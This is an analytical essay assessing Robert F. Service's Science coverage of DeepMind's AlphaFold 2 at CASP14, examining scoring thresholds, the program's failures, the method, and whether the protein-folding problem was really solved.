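# Robert F. Service's "The game has changed": Science magazine's reporting on AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

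## What Service reported, and the contest and program behind it

AlphaFold 2 is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built it and in 2020 entered it in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a blind test called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The program did far better than any other entrant. The journal *Science* covered the result three times in under three weeks, each time with reporting by Robert F. Service, a staff reporter who writes mainly about chemistry, materials and energy.

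### The three texts

Service's story, *'The game has changed.' AI triumphs at solving protein structures* (2020), appeared online on 30 November, the day the CASP14 conference opened. It began with the unhedged claim that "Artificial intelligence (AI) has solved one of biology's grand challenges". Service credited the announcement to "leading structural biologists" and the contest's organisers, and reported that they expected the method to dramatically speed up the creation of new medicines. He then covered the contest's history, the program's median score of 92.4 out of 100 and, briefly, its method. Near the end he mentioned one protein on which the program had done badly, and a task its makers had yet to take on, predicting the structures of several proteins working together.

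Service quoted five scientists. Janet Thornton, director emeritus of the European Bioinformatics Institute, called the achievement "fantastic", and the story closes with her describing it as a beginning, not an end. John Moult of the University of Maryland, who co-founded CASP, said he never thought he would see this in his lifetime. He also explained that scores above 90 count as on par with experiment. The headline phrase came from Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology and a CASP judge, who had given the program a protein from his own laboratory as a check against cheating. Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist at the Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology, called the result "a stunning advance on the protein folding problem". John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development at DeepMind, admitted that the previous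 version's predictions were far from biologically relevant.

Most of these people had some connection with the event. Jumper worked for the company, Moult ran the contest and Lupas judged it. Thornton was an outsider, as the organisers' press release, CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), stated. Ramakrishnan's words match part of a longer statement in the company's announcement of the same day, DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), so Service probably took them from there rather than from an interview. None of this makes the praise insincere, and blind judging gave Moult and Lupas good grounds for it. But Service quoted nobody who doubted the main claim, and his opening sentence is stronger than the organisers' own statements. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, called the problem "largely solved for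 single proteins" in the press release. Moult told *Nature*, "In some sense the problem is solved", in a report republished as Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

The print version, Service's *'The game has changed.' AI triumphs at protein folding* (2020), followed on 4 December. Most of the differences look like cuts for space, though a few shift the sense, and not all in one direction. Laboratory methods that could take "months or years" online could take "years" in print, which makes the old way look slower. AlphaFold 2 "faltered noticeably" on one protein online and merely "faltered" in print. The 2018 predictions went from "too coarse to be useful" to "too coarse". The "leading structural biologists" vanished, leaving the organisers to make the announcement alone. The new headline matters more than any of these. "Protein folding"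 is an older and wider name than "protein structures": it can also cover the physics that fixes a protein's shape and the route by which the chain gets there. (Editors usually write headlines, so the change may not be Service's own.)

*Science*'s abstract of the print story describes a narrower benefit for medicine than either news text does, saying only that the work would help researchers find protein targets for new drugs. According to the abstract, the organisers also predicted that other groups would match DeepMind within "a matter of months", a forecast that appears in neither news text.

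Service, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), *Runners-up*, appeared on 18 December and covered the nine advances that had come closest to being the journal's Breakthrough of the Year. Service's entry on AlphaFold 2 narrowed the claim in his November story to "most" protein structures, but the summary at the head of the feature kept the earlier wording, that a program "has solved" one of biology's biggest challenges. None of the three texts discusses misuse or any other risk of AI.

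### What a structure is and how laboratories measure one

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, usually dozens to many hundreds long. The chain folds up on itself, and its structure is the positions its atoms then occupy, both in the backbone and in the side chains that stick out from it. This shape largely determines what the protein does. It also matters for drugs, which often work by lodging in a pocket on a protein's surface.

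Laboratories have three main ways to find those positions. In x-ray crystallography, researchers crystallise the protein, fire x-rays through it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern of spots. The spots show how strong each scattered wave was but not its phase (where its peaks fall), so researchers may be unable to interpret the data until they have a roughly correct model to start from. In cryo-electron microscopy, they flash-freeze many copies of the protein and combine the images. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) helps show which atoms lie near one another in solution. Crystallography still dominates. It produced 42 of the 52 experimental structures that arrived in time for CASP14, while cryo-electron microscopy produced seven and NMR three, according to the organisers' overview of the round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), *Critical Assessment of Methods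 of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

Service wrote that such methods had solved about 170,000 of more than 200 million known proteins. The 170,000 figure is the number of entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, which holds many near-duplicates. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of distinct solved proteins at around 100,000, so the gap between solved and known proteins was wider than Service reported.

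Computing a protein's shape seemed possible because in 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself, which implied that the sequence holds the information for the shape. Getting that information out by brute force is hopeless. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the standard illustration: a protein of 100 residues sampling shapes at random would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years. Simulating the motion of the atoms works better, but according to the same paper it had succeeded only for small proteins of ten to 80 residues. Service was right about this and about progress being slow.

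### How CASP works

In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who had served as CASP assessors, recall that several new methods in the early 1990s seemed to be solving the problem but did little in practice. They add that some successes might have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures the predictors already knew. Moult and others set up the first round of CASP in 1994 to rule out postdiction.

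Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. They release only the sequences. Research groups get about three weeks to send back models, and automatic servers get 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures, knowing each entrant only by a number (AlphaFold 2 was group 427). Service described the essentials correctly. His "about 100 proteins" is loose, though it agrees with the press release. The 52 experimental structures, some of them complexes, yielded 68 targets, which the assessors divided into 96 units for scoring.

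The main score, GDT_TS, uses one carbon atom per residue, the alpha carbon, as a marker for where the backbone runs. A computer lays the model over the measured structure as well as it can and counts the percentage of markers that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

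A model with 60% of its residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 82.5. Residues that are far off don't count toward the score, so one badly placed loop cannot ruin a good model's result, whereas it can under RMSD, which measures a typical distance between predicted and measured positions. Very roughly, a score of 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

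Service traced the scores on the hardest targets from about 20 in 1994 to 40 in 2016 and 60 in 2018, and the assessors' histories support these figures. Lupas called the starting point "a complete catastrophe", which was hardly an exaggeration, since a random model typically scores between 20 and 30, according to the overview of the 2018 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). After some early gains, progress nearly stopped from 2002 until 2016.

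### What Service got wrong about the 2018 program

Service's explanation of the rise in scores doesn't fit the hardest proteins. He wrote that by 2016 groups had reached 40 on these proteins mostly by using known structures of closely related proteins, and that in 2018 the first AlphaFold "relied on this comparative strategy" while adding deep learning. Biologists call such a known structure a template, and predictors at CASP had relied mainly on templates for most of its history. But the hardest class, the free-modelling targets, consists by definition of proteins for which a sequence search finds no template, so something else must have raised the scores on them.

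Mutation statistics can help show which residues touch in a folded protein. If a mutation makes one of two touching residues bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other changes to make room, so over evolutionary time the two tend to change together. When hundreds of related sequences are aligned, these paired changes show up as correlated columns. The idea is old, but for years it gave poor results, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also correlate even if they don't touch. From about 2010, methods that weighed all pairs at once could separate direct links from indirect ones. The precision of the best contact predictions in CASP, long stuck at a little over 20%, reached 47% in 2016. Deep learning raised it to 70% in 2018.

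The first AlphaFold belonged to this line of work. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe how it ran. The program searched for related sequences, aligned them and extracted the correlations. A neural network of the kind used for recognising images then predicted, for every pair of residues i and j, a probability distribution over the distance d<sub>ij</sub> between them. To turn those distributions into a shape, the program added up a penalty, in essence

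V = −Σ [log P(d<sub>ij</sub> | sequence, alignment) − log P(d<sub>ij</sub> | length)]

The second term subtracts what one would expect of any chain of that length. Further terms account for backbone angles and for atoms that bump into each other. The program adjusted the chain step by step to minimize the total, restarting many times and keeping the best result.

*De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, which Evans, Jumper and colleagues presented for DeepMind at the 2018 conference, states that the system was "exclusively" free-modelling and used no templates, apart from a hand adjustment to how two proteins were cut into domains. On free-modelling targets, the system predicted the overall shape to a high standard for 24 of 43 domains, against 14 for the next best method. But it depended heavily on related sequences. Senior's companion talk, *Deep Learning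 for de novo structure modelling*, reports that the network's precision on one set of hard targets fell from 50.7% to 13.6% without the alignment data.

Service may have confused related sequences with related structures, which is easy to do. The network did learn from known structures during training, but his sentence is specifically about structures closely related to the target, and it is wrong. The 2018 program used no templates, and AlphaFold 2 accepted them optionally, so the mistake slightly distorts the story by suggesting that DeepMind stopped relying on known related structures in 2020.

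Service's statement that DeepMind beat the competition in 2018 "by an average of 15% on each structure" also needs qualifying, because Lupas and colleagues found that the first AlphaFold had the best model in only about a third of cases, with its larger leads on the harder targets. They called that performance "more incremental than transformational".

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind rebuilt the program almost entirely for 2020, but it still starts by using standard tools to search databases of natural sequences, one of which covers more than two billion. The tools arrange the related sequences they find into a multiple sequence alignment. The program also takes in up to four templates, if there are any, according to DeepMind's conference slides (Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020), *AlphaFold 2*). AlphaFold 2 works directly on the alignment, whereas the 2018 version first reduced it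 to summary statistics.

AlphaFold 2 keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue; the other has a cell for every pair of residues and gradually comes to represent their relative positions. A stack of 48 processing blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. The blocks rely mainly on attention, a technique from machine translation. Each item in a table gets three strings of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each item's query with every other item's key, and the better the match, the more the other item's value contributes to the first item's update. Training determines what the queries and keys pick out, so nobody has to specify beforehand which residues matter to which. At the outset, residue 5 can draw on residue 300 as readily as on residue 6, which suits proteins because folding often brings distant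 parts of the chain together.

The distances among any three residues must also form a possible triangle, so none can exceed the sum of the other two. A program that guesses each distance separately can easily break this rule. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, which pushes the whole table towards a shape that could exist in space.

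A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body that can move and turn freely. All the residues start at the same point, facing the same way, and repeated updates move them into place and set the side chains. The chain can break during these updates, which lets every region improve at once. At the end, a conventional model of atomic forces removes the remaining clashes but doesn't make the backbone more accurate.

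The program then feeds its output back in and runs again. Jumper and colleagues (2021) tracked this process by reading off a structure after every block over four passes, for a total of 192 structures. For LmrP, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging pieces through nearly all of them.

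AlphaFold 2 outputs a confidence score for each residue along with its coordinates. The score estimates how well the distances around that residue would match an experiment. DeepMind used these scores to choose among the outputs of five separately trained models. On 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76, which makes the scores useful but not a guarantee. The CASP14 entry also involved some manual intervention. According to the slides, the team added five sequences to ORF8's alignment and folded one very long protein in four parts.

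In 2018 the network learned to predict distances accurately, and a separate procedure built a structure from them. AlphaFold 2's stages are trained together, by measuring the error in the final coordinates and adjusting every stage of the network to reduce it.

Service summarized all this as an "attention algorithm" that works as a person might do a jigsaw puzzle, first joining pieces into small clumps and then looking for ways to fit the clumps together. This describes the intermediate structures fairly well. Lupas and colleagues also thought the network seemed to search for the best local solutions and assemble the whole from them, and in DeepMind's videos of two larger proteins, the separate domains take shape early while their packing keeps shifting. But the analogy is misleading about attention itself, which lets information pass between distant parts of the protein from the start.

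Service's details on the training are close to DeepMind's announcement. The "128 machine learning processors" were 128 cores, the computing units inside Google's specialised chips, not 128 separate chips. Service overstates the training data when he writes that the team trained the program on "all 170,000 or so" known structures. DeepMind gave the number without the "all", and the published method used only structures released by 30 April 2018, plus the program's own confident predictions for sequences of unknown structure.

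The larger omission in his account is the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold 2 uses along with the target's own sequence. Neither the online nor the print story mentions it, although DeepMind's announcement that day did. A reader would conclude that the program predicts a shape from one sequence and what it learned from known structures. But its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

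## Whether the predictions were as accurate as experiments

Service based his comparison with laboratory methods on two numbers, AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS of 92.4 and the threshold of 90, above which scores count as on par with experiment, according to Moult. He reported both correctly, but the threshold is less firm than it seems, and the median doesn't show how much the scores varied.

### Where the threshold of 90 comes from

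A score above 90 leaves room for large local errors. Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a model places 170 of them within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 186 within 2, 194 within 4 and 198 within 8. Those counts are 85%, 93%, 97% and 99% of the chain, so

GDT_TS = (85 + 93 + 97 + 99) / 4 = 93.5

The model passes, yet six residues are more than 4 ångströms out of place, which is more than the distance between neighbouring alpha carbons. If those six form the site where the protein does its chemical work, the model is wrong about the most important part of the protein. GDT_TS also ignores side chains, but *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's predictions for side chains buried inside the proteins generally matched the experiments. For the backbone, a score of 90 corresponds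 to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms and a score of 80 to about 2.5, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

The organisers gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 90. In a note to their press release, which IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* reprinted for crystallographers, they explained that the differences remaining above this score are small, about the size expected from experimental errors and artefacts. The second reason comes from earlier rounds of the contest. In each round, the organisers plot the best score on every target against the target's difficulty and draw a line through the points. In earlier rounds, these lines reached about 90 for the easiest targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues took that as roughly the highest score anyone could expect, since the measured structures also contain errors.

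The historical argument is weak. Those lines show how well the best predictors did on the easiest proteins, and errors in the predictions could have kept the scores down as easily as errors in the experiments. In CASP14 the line started at about 95, so 90 was evidently not the limit. A better benchmark would be the difference between two independent measurements of the same protein, but neither of the organisers' reasons includes that comparison.

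Lupas and colleagues set the threshold at 95 without deriving it, and the median of 92.4 falls short. Their paper also describes 92.4 as in the range of experimental structures, so they don't seem to have held firmly to 95. The threshold is best understood as a convention among experts. Service was right to attribute the one he reported to Moult, but his readers could not have known that Lupas, whom he also quoted, would publish a higher one within six months.

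### What the median leaves out

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, which gives almost no information about how low the scores in the lower half were. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) give DeepMind's own count in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. Taking the best of the five models the team could submit for each target, 58 of 92 domains scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70. So 34 domains, more than a third, missed the threshold of 90 for matching experiment, and five of those didn't score above 70. Using the best of five raised the average only slightly, from 88.0 for the first-choice models to 88.8.

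The organisers said in a press release on the day of the announcement that about two-thirds of the targets had scored above 90. Service left this out, though no other one-line addition would have qualified his story more. He did report a median of 87 for the most challenging proteins, but didn't point out that this is below the threshold he had given a few paragraphs earlier. On the free-modelling targets, only about 30% of the best models scored above 90, while about 75% scored 80 or more. On the easiest class, the lowest score was 90.

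However, a score below 90 may reflect poor experimental data rather than an error by the program. The hardest targets tended to have the poorest data, because proteins from well-studied families usually give better crystals. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that agreement between model and experiment fell with the quality of the x-ray data, and was lower still for cryo-electron microscopy. With so few targets, they could not separate the effects of difficulty and poor data.

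Crystals can also distort proteins. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, looked at seven targets where small regions of the best models disagreed with the crystal structure. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 lay close to a point where neighbouring molecules in the crystal touch. The organisers concluded that the models were probably nearer to the protein's natural shape in these regions. That is plausible, but surface residues often lie near such contacts anyway, so a comparison with regions where model and crystal agreed would have made the case stronger.

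It is also unclear how well the CASP scores carry over to proteins in general. Bouatta and colleagues note that a newly solved structure picked at random would usually be easier to predict than a CASP target. On the other hand, a protein can become a target only if some laboratory solves its structure, and the assessors cannot score floppy regions that don't show up in the experiment.

### The proteins on which AlphaFold 2 did badly

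Service mentioned one failure, which he described as "an amalgam of 52 small repeating segments" that distort one another as they assemble. The target, T1047s1, was in fact a single chain, one of the building blocks of a structure in the flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. AlphaFold 2's best model scored 50.47. According to Jumper and colleagues, the program identified a very long beta sheet, a surface made of stretches of chain lying side by side, but got its curl and its angle to the rest of the chain wrong. In the finished assembly, part of each chain takes the place of the corresponding part of its neighbour, so the chain's shape depends heavily on the chains around it.

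The sources disagree about how many chains there are. The organisers give 52, while DeepMind's paper describes 78 copies of one protein. The organisers' figure fits the flagellum's LP ring, a kind of bushing that holds the spinning rod in place. Yamaguchi, Makino and colleagues found in *Structure of the molecular bushing of the bacterial flagellar motor* (2021) that this ring has 26-fold symmetry and consists of two different proteins, which makes 52 chains. Each copy of one protein, FlgH, touches six other copies. Service's 52 was therefore probably right, although the pieces are separate chains of two kinds rather than repeats of one segment.

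Entrants did not know how the chains fit together, and everyone modelled the subunit as if it were alone, so the organisers argue that the miss was not really a computational failure. That is a fair assessment of the program, but it is less useful to a biologist, who wants the shape the protein has in the cell. The organisers concede that the model represents this shape poorly.

AlphaFold 2 had other bad results besides T1047s1, including a worse one. It scored about 47 on T1029 and 67 on T1027, two of the three targets that laboratories had solved by NMR. Service mentioned neither. The two low scores had quite different explanations.

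NMR produces a list of signals, each indicating that two hydrogen atoms lie within about 5 ångströms of each other. Huang and colleagues checked how well every model and experimental structure accounted for these signals. Their measure is 0 for a chain that flexes at random and 1 for the best fit the data allow, and accurate structures generally score above 0.6.

For T1029, a protein that helps a cyanobacterium regulate biofilm formation, the experimental structure scored only 0.19 to 0.27, and more than half of all the CASP14 predictions fitted the data better. The original analysis had relied on the least ambiguous signals and left out many others. Huang and colleagues, who included some of the original researchers, reanalysed the spectra using AlphaFold 2's models as a guide and calculated a new structure, which scored 0.66 to 0.69. AlphaFold 2's GDT_TS rose from about 47 to about 90 when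 measured against this new structure.

Using a prediction to correct the experiment that was supposed to test it is an obvious worry, but the team did not simply copy the prediction. The final calculation started from a stretched-out chain, not from AlphaFold 2's coordinates. The new structure also fits a second kind of NMR measurement better than the old one did, and it fits the signals slightly better than AlphaFold 2's models do.

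For T1027, a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, however, the experimental structures scored higher (0.64 to 0.68) than AlphaFold 2's best model (0.58). The program had packed a helix from the end of the chain into the protein's core, where the experimental structures have a helix from the beginning. The protein is unusually mobile, and a few unexplained signals would make sense if a small share of the molecules took up AlphaFold 2's arrangement. Huang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that needs more data, so for now the experimental structures are better supported.

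On the third NMR target, T1055, AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Its best model scored higher than the experimental structure on the overall measure, 0.63 to 0.58, mostly because its side chains were packed more plausibly. But 54 individual signals fit only the experimental structure, compared with seven that fit only the prediction.

A more basic difficulty is that a score against a single structure doesn't show whether a model matches another form of the same protein. LmrP, the drug pump mentioned earlier, switches between a form open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. AlphaFold 2's first-choice model was open to the inside, but the crystal contained a large molecule that held the pump open to the outside. Jumper and colleagues had expected two forms and deliberately submitted some models of the outward-facing one. Of all the groups' models, their third was the closest to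 the crystal structure. They also cite later spectroscopy suggesting that their first-choice model was correct for the inward-facing form.

### The cheating suspicion and Lupas's protein

Service's best anecdote is about the organisers' fear that DeepMind had cheated. Lupas and colleagues give more detail. In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the astonishing models from group 427, which was still anonymous. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that either the group was close to solving the folding problem or "they cheated somehow".

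Lupas's laboratory could test how accurate the predictions were. For almost a decade it had held x-ray data on a membrane receptor from an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium, but it could not work out the structure because the phases were missing. Researchers can estimate missing phases by molecular replacement. They take a model of the protein, find the position in the crystal that best explains the measured spots, and use the phases calculated from the model. If the model is badly wrong, no position works, or the resulting map makes no sense. The receptor became target T1100. Nobody had its full structure, so nobody could have leaked it. NMR structures of its separate domains existed, but they had already failed as starting models, so copying them would not have been enough.

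AlphaFold 2's model worked. According to Service, Lupas's team fitted the data to it within half an hour, after ten years of trying. This was about as good a test for cheating as one could ask for, because no one had yet been able to interpret the data.

The result was less impressive as evidence of experimental accuracy. Lupas told Service that it was "almost perfect", but the model scored only about 80, well short of Moult's threshold. The next best groups scored about 55. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) explains part of the shortfall. The protein has two long helices, roughly 75 and 90 ångströms, which bend gently in the crystal but are too straight in AlphaFold 2's model. The longer one bends by 8.5 degrees on average in the crystal and 4.6 in the model. Over that length, the difference is enough that aligning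 one end of the model with the crystal structure leaves the other end out of place.

The two papers also differ on whether only AlphaFold 2 could have done it. Lupas and colleagues describe the other groups' models as poor starting points because they had many local errors, while McCoy and colleagues write that several of the submitted models gave a solution. Both may be right, since finding where a model sits in the crystal is easier than completing the structure from there.

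### Predictions as a starting point for experiments

There were other cases like T1100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP14 models helped to solve three difficult crystal structures and one cryo-electron microscopy structure during the contest. A model also exposed an error in a structure that a laboratory had already solved. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the conference, adds that one team had spent about two years on a membrane protein and solved its structure within hours of receiving AlphaFold 2's prediction.

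McCoy and colleagues then tried the method on all 34 crystal structures they could. Using AlphaFold 2's models, they solved 31, 28 of them with a standard procedure, and partly solved two more. The one failure was a simple helix that coils around copies of itself. AlphaFold 2 did not predict its bends accurately enough, so they solved the structure with a generic piece of helix 20 residues long instead.

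This is strong evidence of accuracy, because molecular replacement works only when the model is very close to the true structure. McCoy and colleagues estimate that with data at 3 ångströms resolution, a model of a whole protein typically has to be within about 1 ångström of the true structure. But the researchers removed the parts that AlphaFold 2 had marked as doubtful, and somebody would still have had to rebuild parts of the resulting structures by hand. They also warn that the program's five models usually agree closely even where all five are wrong, so their agreement does not show that they are correct.

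Crystallographers soon made this routine. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, a 2024 review, reports that the main crystallography software packages now accept AlphaFold's predictions as starting models, including for proteins with no known relatives. Another 2024 review, *AlphaFold two years on*, cites work by Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues suggesting that software can now find the phases for a high percentage of crystal structures with little human help.

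### The objection from four structural biologists

In February 2022 *Science* itself published the sharpest challenge to the claim of experimental accuracy, a letter by four senior structural biologists titled *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. Moore, Hendrickson and colleagues (2022) accepted that AlphaFold 2 was far better than anything before it, but argued that its typical error of about 1 ångström matches only experiments of very low resolution.

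Their argument depends on the difference between resolution and error. The resolution of an experiment is, roughly, the finest detail that its data can separate. The error in the positions of the atoms is much smaller, because thousands of measurements and the known lengths of chemical bonds all help to locate each atom. According to the letter, an experiment with a resolution of 3 ångströms already places the alpha carbons with an error far below 1 ångström. An error of 1 ångström corresponds to a resolution of about 4 ångströms at best. The four wrote that predictions this good can help to solve a structure, but cannot by themselves show the chemical detail needed to study how proteins work.

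The Oxford blog post originally compared AlphaFold 2's errors with the 2.5 ångström resolution of a typical experiment, which made the predictions look about as accurate as experiments. Its author added a correction a week later, after readers objected.

If anything, 1 ångström is generous, because DeepMind's main paper on the method, in *Nature*, reports it as a median after excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein. The blog post, using the contest's raw results, put the average RMSD of the first-choice models at 3.8 ångströms, with only 36% of them under 2. But one misplaced tail or domain can greatly increase the RMSD of an otherwise excellent model, so the error for most of each protein is much closer to DeepMind's number. The letter is too harsh in applying the 4 ångström limit to "the best cases", because 1 ångström describes a typical case. The best predictions were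 more accurate, and on one small target made of helices, the blog post found an RMSD of 0.48 ångströms over the whole chain.

John Helliwell, a crystallographer at the University of Manchester, replied within two weeks in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*. He took AlphaFold's prediction for a human enzyme and refined it, adjusting its atoms step by step to fit x-ray data at 2 ångströms from the same enzyme in sheep. The R factor, which measures the disagreement between the observed diffraction spots and those calculated from the model, settled at 21%, normal for such data. The map was clear enough to show a sulfate ion and water molecules that the prediction lacked. Helliwell estimated that such a model would have saved him about a year of his doctorate, which he had spent on this protein.

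His result shows that the prediction was close enough for refinement against good data to correct it. Because refinement moves the atoms, the result doesn't show that the prediction was that accurate beforehand, which was the point of the letter. The test also wasn't blind, since the sheep structure dates from 1995 and was very likely in AlphaFold 2's training data.

Terwilliger and colleagues later compared predictions more directly with maps that crystallographers had calculated from x-ray data without using the deposited structures. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well. But some that the program had marked as very reliable were wrong, either in the positions of whole domains relative to each other or in the local arrangement of the backbone and side chains. Terwilliger calls the predictions "hypotheses", a term Helliwell also adopted.

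## Whether the problem was solved

Biologists use "protein folding" for three different problems, and DeepMind had worked on only one of them. Even if AlphaFold 2 had matched the experimental results for every protein, whether it had solved protein folding would depend on which problem was meant.

### Three problems with one name

*The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) splits the subject into three questions. *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012), a review in *Science*, does much the same.

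Structure prediction is the practical problem of working out a protein's final shape from its sequence. Any method will do, including comparison with known structures, as long as the answer is right.

The folding code is a matter of physics. Anfinsen's experiments suggested that a protein folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces between the atoms and on how freely the chain and the surrounding water can move. Solving the code would mean calculating the shape from those forces, without learning from solved structures.

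The folding mechanism is the route the chain takes as it folds. In 1968 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal argued that the chain must follow a specific pathway, because a random search would take far too long. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this argument fallacious, because the free energy falls as a protein folds and so guides the chain. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each of 100 residues has three possible positions. Trying every combination would take 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, attempts. If each residue could find its best position independently of the others, 300 would be enough. Real residues depend on one another, so the number for a real protein falls somewhere in between. This guidance explains why folding can be fast, but not which parts of a particular protein form first.

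### How Service's wording compares with the organisers'

Service's online headline, about "solving protein structures", correctly identifies the problem at stake. His opening sentence is less clear. It describes the challenge as "predicting how proteins curl up from a linear chain of amino acids", which literally means predicting the route a chain takes to its final shape. The rest of the article is about final shapes, so most readers would have understood the sentence to mean structure prediction. In print, "curl up" became "fold", and the headline became "AI triumphs at protein folding", which suggests all three folding problems.

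Many others used the broad term "protein folding problem" for the narrower problem of predicting a protein's shape. DeepMind defined it as working out what shapes proteins fold into. In the organisers' press release, Thornton described how proteins fold as a mystery that had "remained unsolved" until then. Four years later, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024), an article in Quanta Magazine, still used the narrow definition.

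In the press release, CASP's organisers were more careful about how much of the narrow problem AlphaFold 2 had solved. They wrote that the program could determine the shape of "many" proteins, with accuracy comparable to experiment for about two-thirds of the targets. Kryshtafovych also qualified the claim, calling the problem "largely solved for single proteins". According to a note to editors, the targets were single proteins or domains, "not protein complexes, which are a next frontier".

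Service dropped "largely", "single proteins" and the two-thirds figure. He moved complexes to the second-to-last paragraph of his online story, where they appear as something Jumper's team wants to do next rather than as a limit on the opening claim. He kept the point that other groups had also improved, and he included a limit that the press release left out, the bad prediction for the flagellar protein. The full story therefore gave readers a fair idea that work remained, which they would not have got from the first paragraph alone.

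Service's story also does not include Moult's phrase "In some sense", which Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*, though Moult may never have said it to Service.

Service had covered the question before, in an August 2008 *Science* feature on the state of the field titled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". Ken Dill and Andrej Sali were among the scientists who contributed their views, according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. The 2020 story had a much stronger result to report, but its opening could also have used a qualification like the one in the 2008 title.

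### The argument, and the objection from physics

The case for "solved" has three premises:

1. The problem is to get from a protein's sequence to its structure.
2. AlphaFold 2's predictions match experiment.
3. The CASP14 targets stand for proteins in general.

The second premise holds for about two-thirds of the targets by the organisers' threshold. The four structural biologists who wrote to *Science* in 2022 thought even that was too generous.

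Moore and colleagues also rejected the first premise. They acknowledged that some people would count any method that reliably predicts structure from sequence as a solution, but for them a solution has to start "from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry". They added that AlphaFold 2 was not the final answer even on the looser definition.

In *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (2022), Chen, Hassan and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shapes of proteins without explaining why they fold that way. They compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film. The structures in the Protein Data Bank have already folded, so a program that learns patterns from them can bypass the physics that produced them. Chen and colleagues liken the state of protein science to astronomy after Kepler had found accurate rules for the motions of the planets but before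 Newton had explained them. They expect a physical theory to explain much more than final shapes, including how proteins move and how they bind to other molecules. But they accept that AI has solved the prediction problem "at least in part".

Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers, and it originally set out to learn how they fold. Its statement, *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance*, congratulates DeepMind on structure prediction, but its main point is that AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein reaches its structure. It also recalls a scientist joking that a colleague had already solved protein folding "at least three times". The project has an obvious interest in the problem remaining open, and the statement ends by inviting readers to install its software. Its main point is still correct, and nobody at CASP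 seriously disputed it.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied in 2021 to two versions of the objection. One was that AlphaFold 2 uses related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without that information. They answered that on the hardest CASP14 targets, accuracy did not fall when there were fewer related sequences, although it had in 2016 and 2018. In DeepMind's larger benchmark, accuracy did drop when the alignment contained very few sequences, but some predictions from a single sequence were still highly accurate.

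Later evidence has weakened this reply. In their plans for the 2026 contest, the organisers themselves list proteins with weak evolutionary information among the "critical weaknesses" of current methods (CASP, 2026). General-purpose AI agents seem to depend on similar information. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked coding agents to predict structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures and far worse without it.

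The other version was that a solution should include the folding process. The organisers argued that a program can predict a protein's final structure without knowing how the protein folds. Scientists have designed many new proteins without planning their folding pathways, and those proteins fold successfully. Physics was also less necessary for accuracy than the organisers had expected. In 2008 they had added a category for refining models because they assumed that only physical simulation could supply the last details. In CASP14 no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

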